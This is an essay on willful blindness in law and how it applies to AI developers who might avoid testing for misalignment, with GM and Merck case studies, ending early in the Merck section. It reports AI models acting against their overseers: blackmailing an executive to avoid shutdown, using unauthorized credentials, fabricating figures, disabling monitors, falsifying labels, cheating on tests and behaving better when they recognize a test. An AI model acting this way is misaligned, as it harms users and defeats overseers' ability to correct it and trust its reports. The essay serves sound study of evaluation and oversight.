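# Willful blindness and the incentive for AI developers not to search for misalignment

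## Misalignment, how developers look for it, and what it means not to look

Willful blindness is the legal term for suspecting that a fact is probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. A firm that learns its product is dangerous may have to recall it, delay it or pay for the harm, so it can gain, at least for a while, by never finding out. The problem is old in other industries, and the same question now arises for companies that develop the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Their products are large language models, which are programs that write text and, once a user connects them to tools, carry out tasks on a computer. Such a company might prefer not to learn that its model is misaligned.

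An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developer did not intend. OpenAI disclosed several cases in September 2026. In one, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, a user asked a model for earnings figures. The model searched for exposed API keys (passwords that let one program use another's service) and used them without authorization. When that still did not produce the figures, it made some up and attributed them to the source the user had named.

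Misaligned behavior varies in seriousness. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno puts accidental false statements at the mild end. At the serious end he puts a model with a lasting objective incompatible with human control, which in his reading no study has demonstrated in a released model. The earnings case falls between these, among cases where a model breaks a rule or hides something because doing so helps it finish a task.

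Training produces such behavior. Developers first train a model to imitate an enormous body of human writing, which contains cheating and deception. They then use feedback and reward signals to push it toward answers that seem helpful. If the reward depends on whether a task looks finished, an invented figure can receive as much reward as a real one. Engineers write the training program, but the resulting model is a vast set of numbers. Musheno quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who calls these systems "grown more than they are built." Nobody can read a goal off the numbers as one might read a line of code, so a developer has to watch what its model does to learn what it will do.

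### How a developer looks for it

Developers can't test a model in every situation it might meet, so they rely on proxies, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains. The basic proxy is the *alignment evaluation*, which tests what a model tends to do when it has the chance to misbehave. A capability evaluation measures what a model is able to do. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), says a model's tendencies are significantly harder to determine than its capabilities.

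Most alignment evaluations use a simulated scenario, in which researchers invent a workplace, give the model a task and some tools, and plant a temptation. In a well-known experiment by Anthropic, which Musheno describes, the model read fictional emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It then threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Other scenarios are more routine, and their results are easier to count. In one test, OpenAI starts each run just after an automatic reviewer has refused the model permission for an action, and records how often the model retries or gets round the refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the older model GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting and GPT-6 Astra in none.

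Scenarios written by hand cover only what their writers thought of, which is one reason developers now use other models for much of the work. The best-known tool is Petri, which Anthropic released as open source. According to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), a researcher gives an auditor model a seed instruction, a short description of the kind of audit to run. The auditor invents a matching setting and converses with the target model over many turns, playing the user, the tools and the rest of the world. It can normally roll the conversation back and try another approach. A third model, the judge, then grades the transcript. OpenAI's auditor agents have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task and fabricating replacement records without telling the user.

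Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an automated auditor uncovered 7 of 10 odd behaviors that researchers had deliberately implanted in models. What an automated auditor elicits can also depend on the context it receives, according to the subtitle of *Audit tools of the trade* (2026).

Developers also read the model's reasoning. Current models write out intermediate steps, a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and a second model can scan those steps for signs of trouble. This helps most when a model's actions are ambiguous. A model that fails a test on purpose may give the same answers as one that cannot do the task, and an observer can tell them apart only by their reasoning. A model's *chain-of-thought monitorability* is how far its written reasoning lets an observer detect what it is doing and why. Researchers can also inspect the activations,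 the numbers that pass through the network as it works. They look for patterns that accompany some kind of thought, then suppress or strengthen a pattern and see whether the behavior changes.

Developers also look for misalignment in logs of real use. OpenAI tracks misalignment flags during training and monitors the work its models do inside the company, though it concedes that monitors miss things and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to catch. A newer method, *deployment simulation*, replays recorded work before a model's release. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation unchanged up to its last turn, and had the new model write that turn while another model imitated the tools' responses. Thirty-four of Astra's turns were flagged for behavior a reasonable user would strongly object to, or worse, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one,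 the user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. Outsiders can do something similar with public material. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes audits that continue from real, harmless coding sessions, because invented settings tend to look contrived.

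Finally, a developer can let outsiders test its models. UK AISI and two independent evaluators, Apollo Research and METR, examine some models around the time of release, and in 2025 Anthropic tested OpenAI's models alongside its own. Anthropic found none of them egregiously misaligned but saw concerning behavior from all of them in simulated settings. Outside tests can also be inconclusive. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports METR's attempt to estimate the length of coding task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if runs in which the model broke the rules counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes, and METR endorsed neither figure.

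The developer publishes these results in a *system card*, a report on a model's abilities, tests and risks. A system card that Anthropic published in June 2026 has an alignment chapter that includes reports from pilot users, monitoring of internal use, a review of training data and an automated audit. In April 2026, Anthropic also described an alignment check it ran on Claude Mythos Preview before its own staff began using the model.

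### Why a clean result can mean little

All of these methods can be done well or badly. *Search effort* is how hard a developer looks for misalignment: the money, staff and time it spends, the realism of its tests, and the access it gives to testers. A developer that makes little effort can get clean results without being dishonest. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, the probability that *n* independent runs all look fine is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Apollo put Astra through a simulated research task 10,000 times and caught it falsifying data labels in 17 runs. On the same task, 100 runs had been enough to catch GPT-5.6 Sol, which falsified labels in 36 of them. If Apollo had also stopped at 100 runs for Astra, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

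Running more tests helps only if the tests draw the behavior out. Drawing out abilities or behavior that a model does not show at once is called *elicitation*. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's finding that, on certain tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between versions of a model. For that reason, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish a measured capability as a lower bound, together with the conditions of the test. Both works concern what models can do, but the same reasoning applies to what they tend to do. UK AISI placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, with internet access left on as if by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly. A developer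 that had tried only the stricter wording would have recorded a rate of 0.4% instead of 12%.

The other difficulty is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make its behavior in the test misleading. Tangermann, in *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*, quotes Anthropic's 2025 admission that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized many of its alignment tests and then generally behaved "unusually well." Apollo found that Astra voiced such awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this awareness and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because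 the model so often remarked that it was in a test. OpenAI's card for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger thezvi reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, records more signs of awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

Awareness of being tested can make a model look better or worse than it is, so testers cannot simply discount its score. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) recounts work in which researchers suppressed the activations linked to test awareness and misbehavior increased, which suggests that awareness had made the models look better. But a model may also misbehave because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has consequences, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out. OpenAI found that models which reason a great deal about their graders respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although models that scored better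 on the test still tended to do better in practice, so it remained somewhat useful for comparing them. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the underlying problem formally. If some feature of the test, such as the style of its prompts, correlates even loosely with its being a test, and a model's conduct depends on that feature, the model can behave during the test exactly as an aligned one would, and no finite amount of observation there will distinguish the two.

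Making tests more realistic is the obvious remedy, but it takes work. UK AISI built a simulated coding environment in which it reran real tasks, and models could not reliably distinguish these reruns from real use. They could still identify the alignment tests, because the tasks themselves revealed that they were tests. The institute found no sabotage of safety research in the three Anthropic models it tested there, but cautioned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

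### Five positions a developer can be in

So a developer always knows less than it could, and the reason matters. Suppose a developer runs a new model 100 times through a simulated office task. In one run, the model switches off a monitoring program that was slowing it down and does not mention this in its report. One case in 100 runs is consistent with a true rate of about 0.03% to 5%. Another 10,000 runs in a more realistic setting would give a more precise estimate, but they would take a week, and the launch is near.

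If the developer carefully runs the larger test and sees nothing more, but the released model still switches off customers' monitoring programs, the developer's ignorance is innocent. The auditor found only 7 of the 10 planted behaviors, so developers who search honestly will sometimes miss misalignment.

Suppose instead that nobody follows up. The engineer who saw the odd run assumes it was a glitch in the simulation, the team has no process for reporting such things, and nobody forms a real suspicion. This is negligent ignorance, because a careful developer would have found out. The law may still treat the firm as if it had known, which lawyers call constructive knowledge.

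If the head of the team instead thinks the model probably does this quite generally, and cancels the larger test because a confirmed finding would have to go into the system card and might delay the launch, that is willful blindness. Courts, though, have their own standards for how strong the suspicion must be and how deliberate the avoidance. The developer could also order all 10,000 runs in a crude setting that the model will recognize as a test, and be fairly sure of a clean result. A skipped test is not always willful blindness. The team may have spent the week on a more dangerous behavior, or assumed the worst and fixed the problem without measuring it first.

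A developer can conceal misalignment only if it knows about it. Suppose it runs the larger test, the model switches off the monitor in 150 of 10,000 runs, and the developer leaves the result out of the system card. An employee or a court can later find that result. A willfully blind developer never runs the test, so there is no result to find. From outside, willful blindness looks the same as negligence, because all anyone can see is a missing test. The two differ in what people believed at the time, and perhaps in what they wrote down.

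The last possibility is that the developer finds the 150 cases, publishes them, and releases the model with an explanation. OpenAI did something similar with Astra. It reported a substantial fall in chain-of-thought monitorability but released the model anyway, explaining that Astra respected restrictions better than its predecessor. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents. Either decision may have been wrong, but both companies published information that outsiders can use to argue about it.

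Do developers of advanced AI have the same reason as other firms to avoid learning that their products are dangerous, and does the record to December 2026 show that they have acted on that reason? If so, which rules and institutions would give them an incentive to look hard for misalignment?

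## Willful blindness in law

Many laws punish people only for what they do knowingly. A driver who carries drugs across a border commits no such offense if he doesn't know they are in the car, so a driver who suspects something has a reason not to open the trunk. English and American judges responded by treating some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Besides "willful blindness", Simons (2022) lists "conscious avoidance" and the "ostrich" instruction, American lawyers' name for what a judge tells a jury about the doctrine. Judges still disagree about how strong the suspicion must be and what counts as avoidance.

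### How the doctrine developed

Wilson, in *The Doctrine of Wilful Blindness*, traces the idea to English forgery cases of the early nineteenth century, but scholars usually treat *R v Sleep* (1861) as its source. Sleep had shipped a cask containing copper, some of it stamped with the broad arrow that marked government property, and was charged with possessing naval stores. The judges threw out his conviction because the jury had found only that he had the means of finding out about the mark. One judge pointed out that the jury had found neither that Sleep knew of it nor that he had willfully shut his eyes.

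Lord Sumner drew a related distinction in *The Zamora* (1921), which Wilson quotes at length. Sumner regarded a person's ignorance as willful but real if he declined to learn about something because it was tiresome or distasteful. He thought the ignorance was a pretense if the person already knew the substance and avoided the details because they would undermine his denials.

The leading American decision is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Jewell had driven into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment of his car, and he testified that he did not know the marijuana was there. On the evidence, the jury could have concluded that he had noticed the compartment and had a good idea of its contents, but had avoided finding out so that he could deny responsibility. The trial judge told the jurors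 that they could convict if his ignorance came entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth."

A majority of the appeals court upheld the conviction. It reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge, and that people ordinarily claim to know things they are not certain of. It also worried that if only certainty counted as knowledge, drug traffickers would keep their couriers uncertain, and many couriers could then truthfully testify that they did not know what they were carrying.

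Anthony Kennedy, then a Ninth Circuit judge, dissented with three colleagues. He gave the example of a child whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package in Mexico and who decides to take it home without looking inside. Kennedy argued that the child is innocent unless he is aware of a high probability that the package contains drugs, and that the jury instruction had left out this condition. The instruction had also failed to tell jurors to acquit Jewell if he actually believed the car contained no drugs. The Ninth Circuit's model instruction for trial judges, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, contains both safeguards. Jurors must find that the defendant was aware of a high probability that the fact in question was true and deliberately avoided learning the truth, and they may not convict someone who actually believed otherwise or was merely careless.

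The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Giovanetti* (1990) concerned what counts as avoidance. One defendant, Nicholas Janis, had rented out a house at a bookmaker's request, and an illegal gambling ring took telephone bets there for about eight months. To convict him of helping the ring, the jury had to find that he knew what the house was for. Prosecutors pointed out that it stood a short way down a side street from the road he took to work, so he could easily have driven past to check. Judge Richard Posner answered that Janis had merely failed to be curious. It would have been avoidance if the house had stood on his route to work and he had changed the route for fear of what he might see. The court sent his case back for a new trial because the ostrich instruction had directed the jury to consider avoidance when there was no evidence of it.

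Posner allowed that a person can avoid knowledge without any physical act, by "a cutting off of one's normal curiosity by an effort of will." Someone who has suppressed his curiosity is hard to tell apart from someone who never had any, because both behave the same way. Later courts have let juries infer the suppression from how obvious the signs were. Wisconsin Law Journal (2012) reports a fraud appeal in which the defendant claimed that she had only followed orders. The judges held that a jury could infer deliberate avoidance from her failure to ask questions, given what she already knew. The Ninth Circuit (2016) approved a deliberate-ignorance instruction in the case of a man whom strangers had offered $200 to unload cargo from a boat. He rode for hours in a van to a deserted beach at midnight while, according to a witness, people in the van talked audibly about unloading marijuana. That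 ruling is not binding precedent, but it suggests that a person who asks no questions runs little legal risk when the signs are faint and much more when they are obvious.

### The two-part test

The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. SEB, a French company, had patented a fryer whose outside stays cool. In 1997 the American firm Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, without telling him it had copied SEB's. He failed to find SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the fryer.

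SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam and other retailers to infringe its patent. The justices held that inducement requires knowledge that the induced acts are infringing. They rejected the lower court's standard, deliberate indifference to a known risk, as too loose, but still ruled against Pentalpha on the ground of willful blindness. Justice Samuel Alito's opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, set two requirements for willful blindness. The defendant must personally believe that a fact is highly probable and must act deliberately to avoid learning it. Alito could think of no reason to withhold information from the lawyer except to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability.

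The test for willful blindness requires more than recklessness or negligence. A reckless person knows of a substantial and unjustified risk and goes ahead, while a negligent person should have recognized such a risk but did not. If the head of an AI safety team thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a model switches off monitoring programs and approves its release, she may well be reckless. But one in five is hardly a high probability, and she has not avoided learning anything. If she thinks it very likely and cancels an evaluation to avoid finding out, she meets both requirements. The opinion gives no number for "high probability," so cases in the middle depend on how a jury judges the defendant's state of mind.

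Constructive knowledge belongs with negligence. Wilson quotes an English judge, Devlin, who held in 1951 that merely neglecting to make inquiries is at most constructive knowledge, and that constructive knowledge generally has no place in criminal law. Civil courts use it to decide many claims for compensation.

English courts also speak of *blind-eye knowledge*, after Admiral Nelson, who supposedly raised a telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing an order to withdraw. The House of Lords defined it in *The Star Sea* (2001), a marine insurance case. An insurer need not pay for a loss caused by a ship's unseaworthiness if the owner knowingly sent the ship to sea in that state. Fire had gutted the *Star Sea*, whose captain did not understand how to use its gas extinguishing system. Two other ships under the same management had already suffered serious fires. The trial judge found that the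 managers had not wanted to know about the captain's competence. The Lords nevertheless ruled for the owners. Lord Scott required a firmly grounded suspicion of specific facts, followed by a decision not to confirm them. He reasoned that if refusing to look into a vague suspicion were enough, negligence would count as knowledge.

Kennedy, by then a Supreme Court justice, was the only dissenter in *Global-Tech*, 35 years after his dissent in *Jewell*. He argued that willful blindness is not knowledge, and that judges should not stretch a statute to cover a state of mind that Congress left out. A person who believes there is a high probability that a product infringes a patent may still conclude that it does not, he reasoned, and so does not know that it does. He would have let a jury treat Pentalpha's silence toward its lawyer as evidence that the company actually knew. He also complained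 that the Court seemed to endorse the doctrine for all federal crimes of knowledge without hearing from criminal defense lawyers.

English law is close to what Kennedy wanted. *Knowledge by Any Other Name*, a response to the legal philosopher Alexander Sarch's book *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), names *Westminster City Council v Croyalgrange* (1986) as the leading English authority. In that case, the House of Lords held that a court may infer knowledge from evidence that a defendant deliberately shut his eyes to the obvious. Deliberate blindness is evidence of knowledge on this approach, but the court must still be convinced that the defendant knew. Robbins (1990) went further than Kennedy, arguing in *The Ostrich Instruction* that deliberate ignorance is really a kind of recklessness.

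Kennedy's objection is strongest when the evidence is ambiguous, as it usually is with AI models. An engineer can see a worrying test run, think it probably reflects a real tendency, and then persuade herself that the simulated setup caused it. By the time of release, she may sincerely believe that the model is fine. Even the majority's test would probably excuse her, because it depends on what she believed. A jury would have to decide whether her change of mind was honest.

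### How a company comes to know something

Jewell and Janis were individuals, so a jury had only one person's state of mind to examine in each case. Large companies have thousands of employees, and courts generally attribute to a company whatever an employee learns in the course of the job. That rule does not settle whether the company knew a fact when several employees each know part of it and none knows all of it.

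Federal law required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the bank had not reported a customer who repeatedly withdrew more than that by handing a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000. The trial judge told the jurors to add up what the employees knew, an approach lawyers call *collective knowledge*. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a colleague another and someone else the rest, the bank knew all of it. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, upheld the conviction because a company could otherwise escape the law by dividing up its work.

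Other judges have been wary of pooling employees' knowledge. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled, in a false-claims case against the contractor SAIC, that jurors could not find a guilty state of mind by combining the innocent knowledge of several employees. The ruling matters for willful blindness, which requires both belief and deliberate avoidance. Suppose an engineer believes that a model switches off monitors, and a product manager who has never heard of the problem cancels a larger test to save a week. Combining their knowledge would attribute the engineer's suspicion to the company, but the manager still would not have canceled the test to avoid learning about the problem. It is therefore hard to convict a company on this theory if its engineers' suspicions never reach the people who control the testing budget, even if someone designed the company that way.

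But a company's structure can itself be evidence of avoidance. Simons notes that courts have applied the doctrine in cases of environmental crime, fraud and foreign bribery. One bribery case was the prosecution of Frederic Bourke, who invested in a plan to buy Azerbaijan's state oil company. The organizers bribed officials to bring about the sale. The evidence against Bourke included a recorded call in which he speculated about bribes. He had also helped set up separate American companies so that he and others would not have to sit on the boards of the companies doing the deal. A jury convicted him in 2009, and the appeals court accepted both facts as evidence that he had avoided finding out about the bribes.

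In the 1996 *Caremark* decision, a Delaware judge wrote that a company's directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings them information about the company's compliance with the law. Delaware's courts later held that directors breach this duty if they set up no such system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Directors who set up no system cannot plead ignorance, because that failure is itself the breach. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware corporations, so their directors have this duty.

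For years such suits almost always failed. An exception was *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which arose from a listeria outbreak that killed three people and was traced to Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker. According to the shareholder who sued, managers had received reports of listeria in the plants, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule that managers must tell directors about such reports. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead. Blue Bell's only product was ice cream, so food safety was critical to the whole business, and directors had to try to stay informed about it. A developer whose only important product is a family of AI models looks much like Blue Bell in this respect.

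But the duty is narrow. Directors who set up a reasonable system and pay attention to it have usually done enough, even if the system misses a disaster. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any money goes to the company rather than to the people its product harmed. *Caremark* concerns compliance with law, and it is less clear how much directors must find out about dangers that no law addresses.

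### When ignorance is no defense

People injured by a product can often sue its maker without proving that the maker knew of the danger. The classic American example is *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products* (1973). Clarence Borel developed asbestosis and mesothelioma, a cancer, after more than thirty years of installing insulation that contained asbestos. He sued the manufacturers for failing to warn him and died before the trial. They argued, among other things, that they could not have foreseen the danger to insulation workers. There was evidence that none of them had ever tested their products' effects on these workers.

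The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and its neighbors, upheld a verdict for Borel's widow. Judge John Minor Wisdom wrote that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge and skill in its own product. It has to keep up with scientific research, and courts will presume that it knows what that research has established. It must also test its product in proportion to the danger. A manufacturer that never looked for dangers is therefore no better off, at least as far as compensation goes, than one that found them and kept quiet. Courts may or may not treat a language model as a product, but in ordinary negligence cases they also consider what a careful company would have done to find out about the danger.

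A plaintiff who relies on *Borel* against an AI developer may have less evidence than Borel did. Doctors had been publishing research on asbestos disease since the 1920s and 1930s, so Borel's lawyers could show what an expert would have known. Often only the company that built a new AI model can produce evidence about it. The plaintiff can cite published findings about other companies' models to show that a careful developer would test for such behavior. But she must still persuade a court that a reasonable test of this model would have revealed the defect, and if the company skipped that test, she lacks the best evidence.

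Actual awareness also affects how much a company pays. Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish the defendant, and most states reserve them for conduct much worse than carelessness. Texas requires fraud, malice, or an extreme risk of which the defendant was actually aware. California requires malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. In California, a plaintiff suing a company must also connect the misconduct to an officer, director or managing agent. An executive who has seen a report of 150 monitor shutdowns in 10,000 runs is plainly aware of the risk, while one who has seen nothing may not be. But awareness of a *risk* is enough, so an executive whose suspicion falls short of a "high probability" can still expose the company to punitive damages. Knowledge of a defect can also start the deadline for reporting it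 or recalling the product.

### Three imagined developers

Suppose a law punishes any company for releasing a model it knows will switch off its customers' monitoring programs. Three developers each release such a model, an intruder gets into a customer's network unnoticed, and prosecutors investigate. None of the developers had seen proof of the behavior before release.

One developer had planned a test of 10,000 runs but cancelled it after a smaller test of 100 runs produced a single case of misalignment. The doctrine applies most readily here because there was a specific suspicion and somebody took a definite step to avoid confirming it. Prosecutors would still have to prove what the person who cancelled the test believed, since she could honestly have thought the single case was a fluke. If she had written to a colleague that the model "probably does this everywhere", that message would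 be far more damaging than the test result.

How much her reasons for cancelling matter would also depend on the court. The *Jewell* instruction required that the defendant's ignorance be solely the result of a purpose to avoid the truth, so she might escape liability under it if she mainly wanted to spend the week on a more dangerous behavior. But in *United States v. Heredia* (2007), where the Ninth Circuit reaffirmed *Jewell*, the majority declined to make prosecutors prove that a defendant's motive was to preserve a defense. Kennedy raised the same problem in his *Global-Tech* dissent, using the example of a lawyer who avoids learning whether his client is lying on the witness stand. He thought it was a hard moral question whether that lawyer is as guilty as one who knowingly presents perjury. Someone who cancels a test for a good reason has a similar claim to be less guilty than someone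 who knows.

Another developer has never paid for any testing of this kind. Nobody there has a specific suspicion, because nobody has looked. Its executives have read that other companies' models misbehave in tests, and they presumably suspect that theirs would too. But Lord Scott held in *The Star Sea* that untargeted suspicion is not enough, and under *Giovanetti* a lack of curiosity is not avoidance. A charge that depends on willful blindness would probably fail unless prosecutors found something like a memo advising the company not to test so that it could later deny knowledge.

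In *Contrived Ignorance* (1999), the law professor David Luban explains why this outcome seems wrong. He distinguishes the fox, who arranges his ignorance in advance to have a defense, from the ostrich, who hides from a truth she could not face. A chief executive who decides in the company's first year that it will never test for misalignment, in case it finds some, is a fox. He seems more blameworthy than a frightened manager who cancels one test the week before a launch. But he acts before there is any particular fact to suspect, so the two-part test fits the manager better. Sarch's account is closer to ordinary judgment. He argues that an ignorant wrongdoer can be as culpable as a knowing one when he has seriously breached a duty to inform himself, and a company that builds powerful AI systems and never tests them would have difficulty denying such a breach. Judges have not adopted this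 as the test, and doing so would move the doctrine toward the negligence standard that Posner and Alito both tried to keep out.

Other branches of the law are harsher on this company. Under *Borel*, it had a duty to test in proportion to the danger, so the customer could seek compensation. If its directors never set up a way to hear about safety, shareholders could sue under *Caremark* and *Marchand*. The company could also owe punitive damages if its executives understood that selling an untested model created an extreme risk.

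The remaining developer completed all 10,000 runs, in a crude simulation that its model recognizes as a test, and got a clean result. Its conduct resembles that of Pentalpha, which also made an inquiry but arranged it so that the answer would be reassuring. Wilson's Canadian cases are similar. In one, a man who bought tires at a suspiciously low price asked the seller twice whether they were stolen, accepted his assurances, and failed to overturn his conviction for possessing stolen goods. In another, a buyer of cheap copper asked where it came from. When the seller told him never to mind, the buyer asked nothing more, and the judge convicted him.

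The comparison is fair only if the developer knew that the test was uninformative and chose it for that reason. Many developers know that their models recognize tests, but recognition is not in itself a sign of misbehavior. A developer with results as inconclusive as Apollo's on GPT-6 Astra may not believe that misbehavior is highly probable, and willful blindness requires that belief. The same analysis would apply to a company that chose a model design because it made the model's reasoning harder to read.

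Pentalpha also hid the crucial fact from the person it had asked to investigate. A developer that tells customers and outside testers how often its model recognizes a test has done the opposite. A developer is much closer to Pentalpha if it has a realistic alternative, such as replaying recorded work from its own staff, and rejects it because the crude test gives better numbers. Prosecutors would need a record of why the team chose its simulation. Without one, the developer can reply that realistic tests are hard to build, as UK AISI found with its own.

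## Companies that avoided finding out

Prosecutors seldom get a record of why a company decided not to investigate a possible problem. But lawsuits and government investigations of a few companies in other industries have produced emails, memos and testimony about how staff responded to one. In each case it helps to know what warning the company had, which inquiry it avoided, what it would have been required to do had it known, and what happened in the end.

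### General Motors and the ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling the Chevrolet Cobalt and similar small cars because the ignition switch turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the switch from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. This stalled the engine, disabled the power steering and power brakes, and kept the airbags from inflating in a crash. Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) reports a toll of 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

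GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken more than a decade. His team interviewed over 230 witnesses. Valukas told a Senate subcommittee that GM's engineers had known about the stalls since the cars went into production (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). One engineer had approved a switch far below GM's own specification, and the colleagues who investigated the Cobalt did not learn this until 2013. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a notice GM sent its dealers in February 2005, which warned that drivers could turn off the ignition by accident and suggested that customers take unessential items off their key chains. GM did not send the notice to customers.

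The engineers who investigated the problem in 2004 and 2005 did not realize that the airbags would not deploy when the ignition was in "accessory". They treated a stall as a matter of "customer convenience", reasoning that the driver could still steer. GM's committees therefore argued about whether a repair was worth its cost. In March 2005 the staff presented one committee with two "best solutions", neither of which improved the switch. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) quotes Valukas's conclusion that the decision not to call the problem a safety issue directly affected how urgently GM worked on it.

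That decision also had a legal effect. Under federal law, a carmaker that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it is related to safety must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days. It must also recall the cars and repair them at its own expense. A company that classes a stall as an inconvenience has not decided that the defect is related to safety, so on a literal reading the five days never begin. Federal judges in Washington closed part of this gap in the 1980s by holding that the duty also begins when a company *should* have decided that a defect affects safety. But NHTSA must then find out what information the company had, which it may not be able to do for years.

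GM's staff were careful about words that might start the deadline for reporting a defect. A draft of a December 2005 service bulletin said that the cars could "stall", but GM removed the word before sending the bulletin out. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) quotes Valukas's explanation that "stall" was a "hot" word because it might suggest that the car needed a recall instead of a bulletin. In 2008 GM trained engineers with a presentation that listed 69 phrases to avoid, including "deathtrap", according to The Hill's *GM to staff*. ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* gives some of the approved substitutes, such as "issue, condition, matter" for "problem" and "does not perform to design" for "defect".

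Some of this has an innocent explanation. Engineers exaggerate in emails, and a plaintiff's lawyer can present a joke about deathtraps as a confession. The presentation told staff to be "factual, not fantastic". But a manager who reads that a switch does not perform to design can't tell whether people are dying. Several employees told Valukas they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want notes. According to Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*, Valukas called this belief an urban myth, so the lawyers may never have given such an instruction. Whether or not they did, the lack of notes limited what people in other departments could learn.

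From 2007, GM's staff knew that airbags were failing to inflate in Cobalt crashes. The company's databases held enough information to connect these failures with the ignition switch, but nobody at GM used it. People outside the company made the connection that year. Insurance Journal (2014) reports that a product safety team tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot. The engineer who had approved the weak switch authorized a stronger one in 2006 without changing the part number, and he later misled GM's investigators by telling them he had never changed the switch. As a result, they could not understand why crashes in later models looked so different.

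In 2011 GM's outside lawyers warned that the company might owe punitive damages for leaving the problem alone so long. In 2013 an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took apart ignition switches from different years and compared them, which GM could have done at any time. GM still took ten more months to order the recall. NHTSA (2014) complained that the responsible team met on December 17, 2013, did not agree to report the defect, and did not meet again until January 31.

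GM admitted in a consent order with NHTSA that it had missed the five-day deadline, and paid $35 million, the largest penalty the regulator could then impose. The company dismissed 15 employees, and a compensation fund paid victims and their families about $595 million. In 2015 GM also agreed to forfeit $900 million to settle criminal charges. According to *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture* (2015), GM admitted failing to disclose the defect from the spring of 2012 to February 2014. The criminal case covered only those last two years, when people at GM knew what was wrong. GM faced no criminal penalty for failing to work that out in the seven or eight years before, though far more cars went on sale in that time.

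NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) notes that Valukas found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up. Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, wrote to him that his report amounted to a corporate defense against criminal charges. It claimed that he had left out documents in which GM's top managers treated stalling as a safety defect. If the group was right, some people at GM had reason to think the "customer convenience" label for stalling was false, and GM's ignorance was much less honest than Valukas thought. The criticism deserves some weight because Valukas chaired a law firm that worked for GM. Still, nobody has produced a message in which an engineer says he would rather not know about the airbags.

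### Merck and the missing trial

Merck started selling Vioxx (rofecoxib) in 1999 as an arthritis painkiller that would be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. It withdrew the drug in September 2004 because a trial had found extra heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it. About 80 million people had taken it by then.

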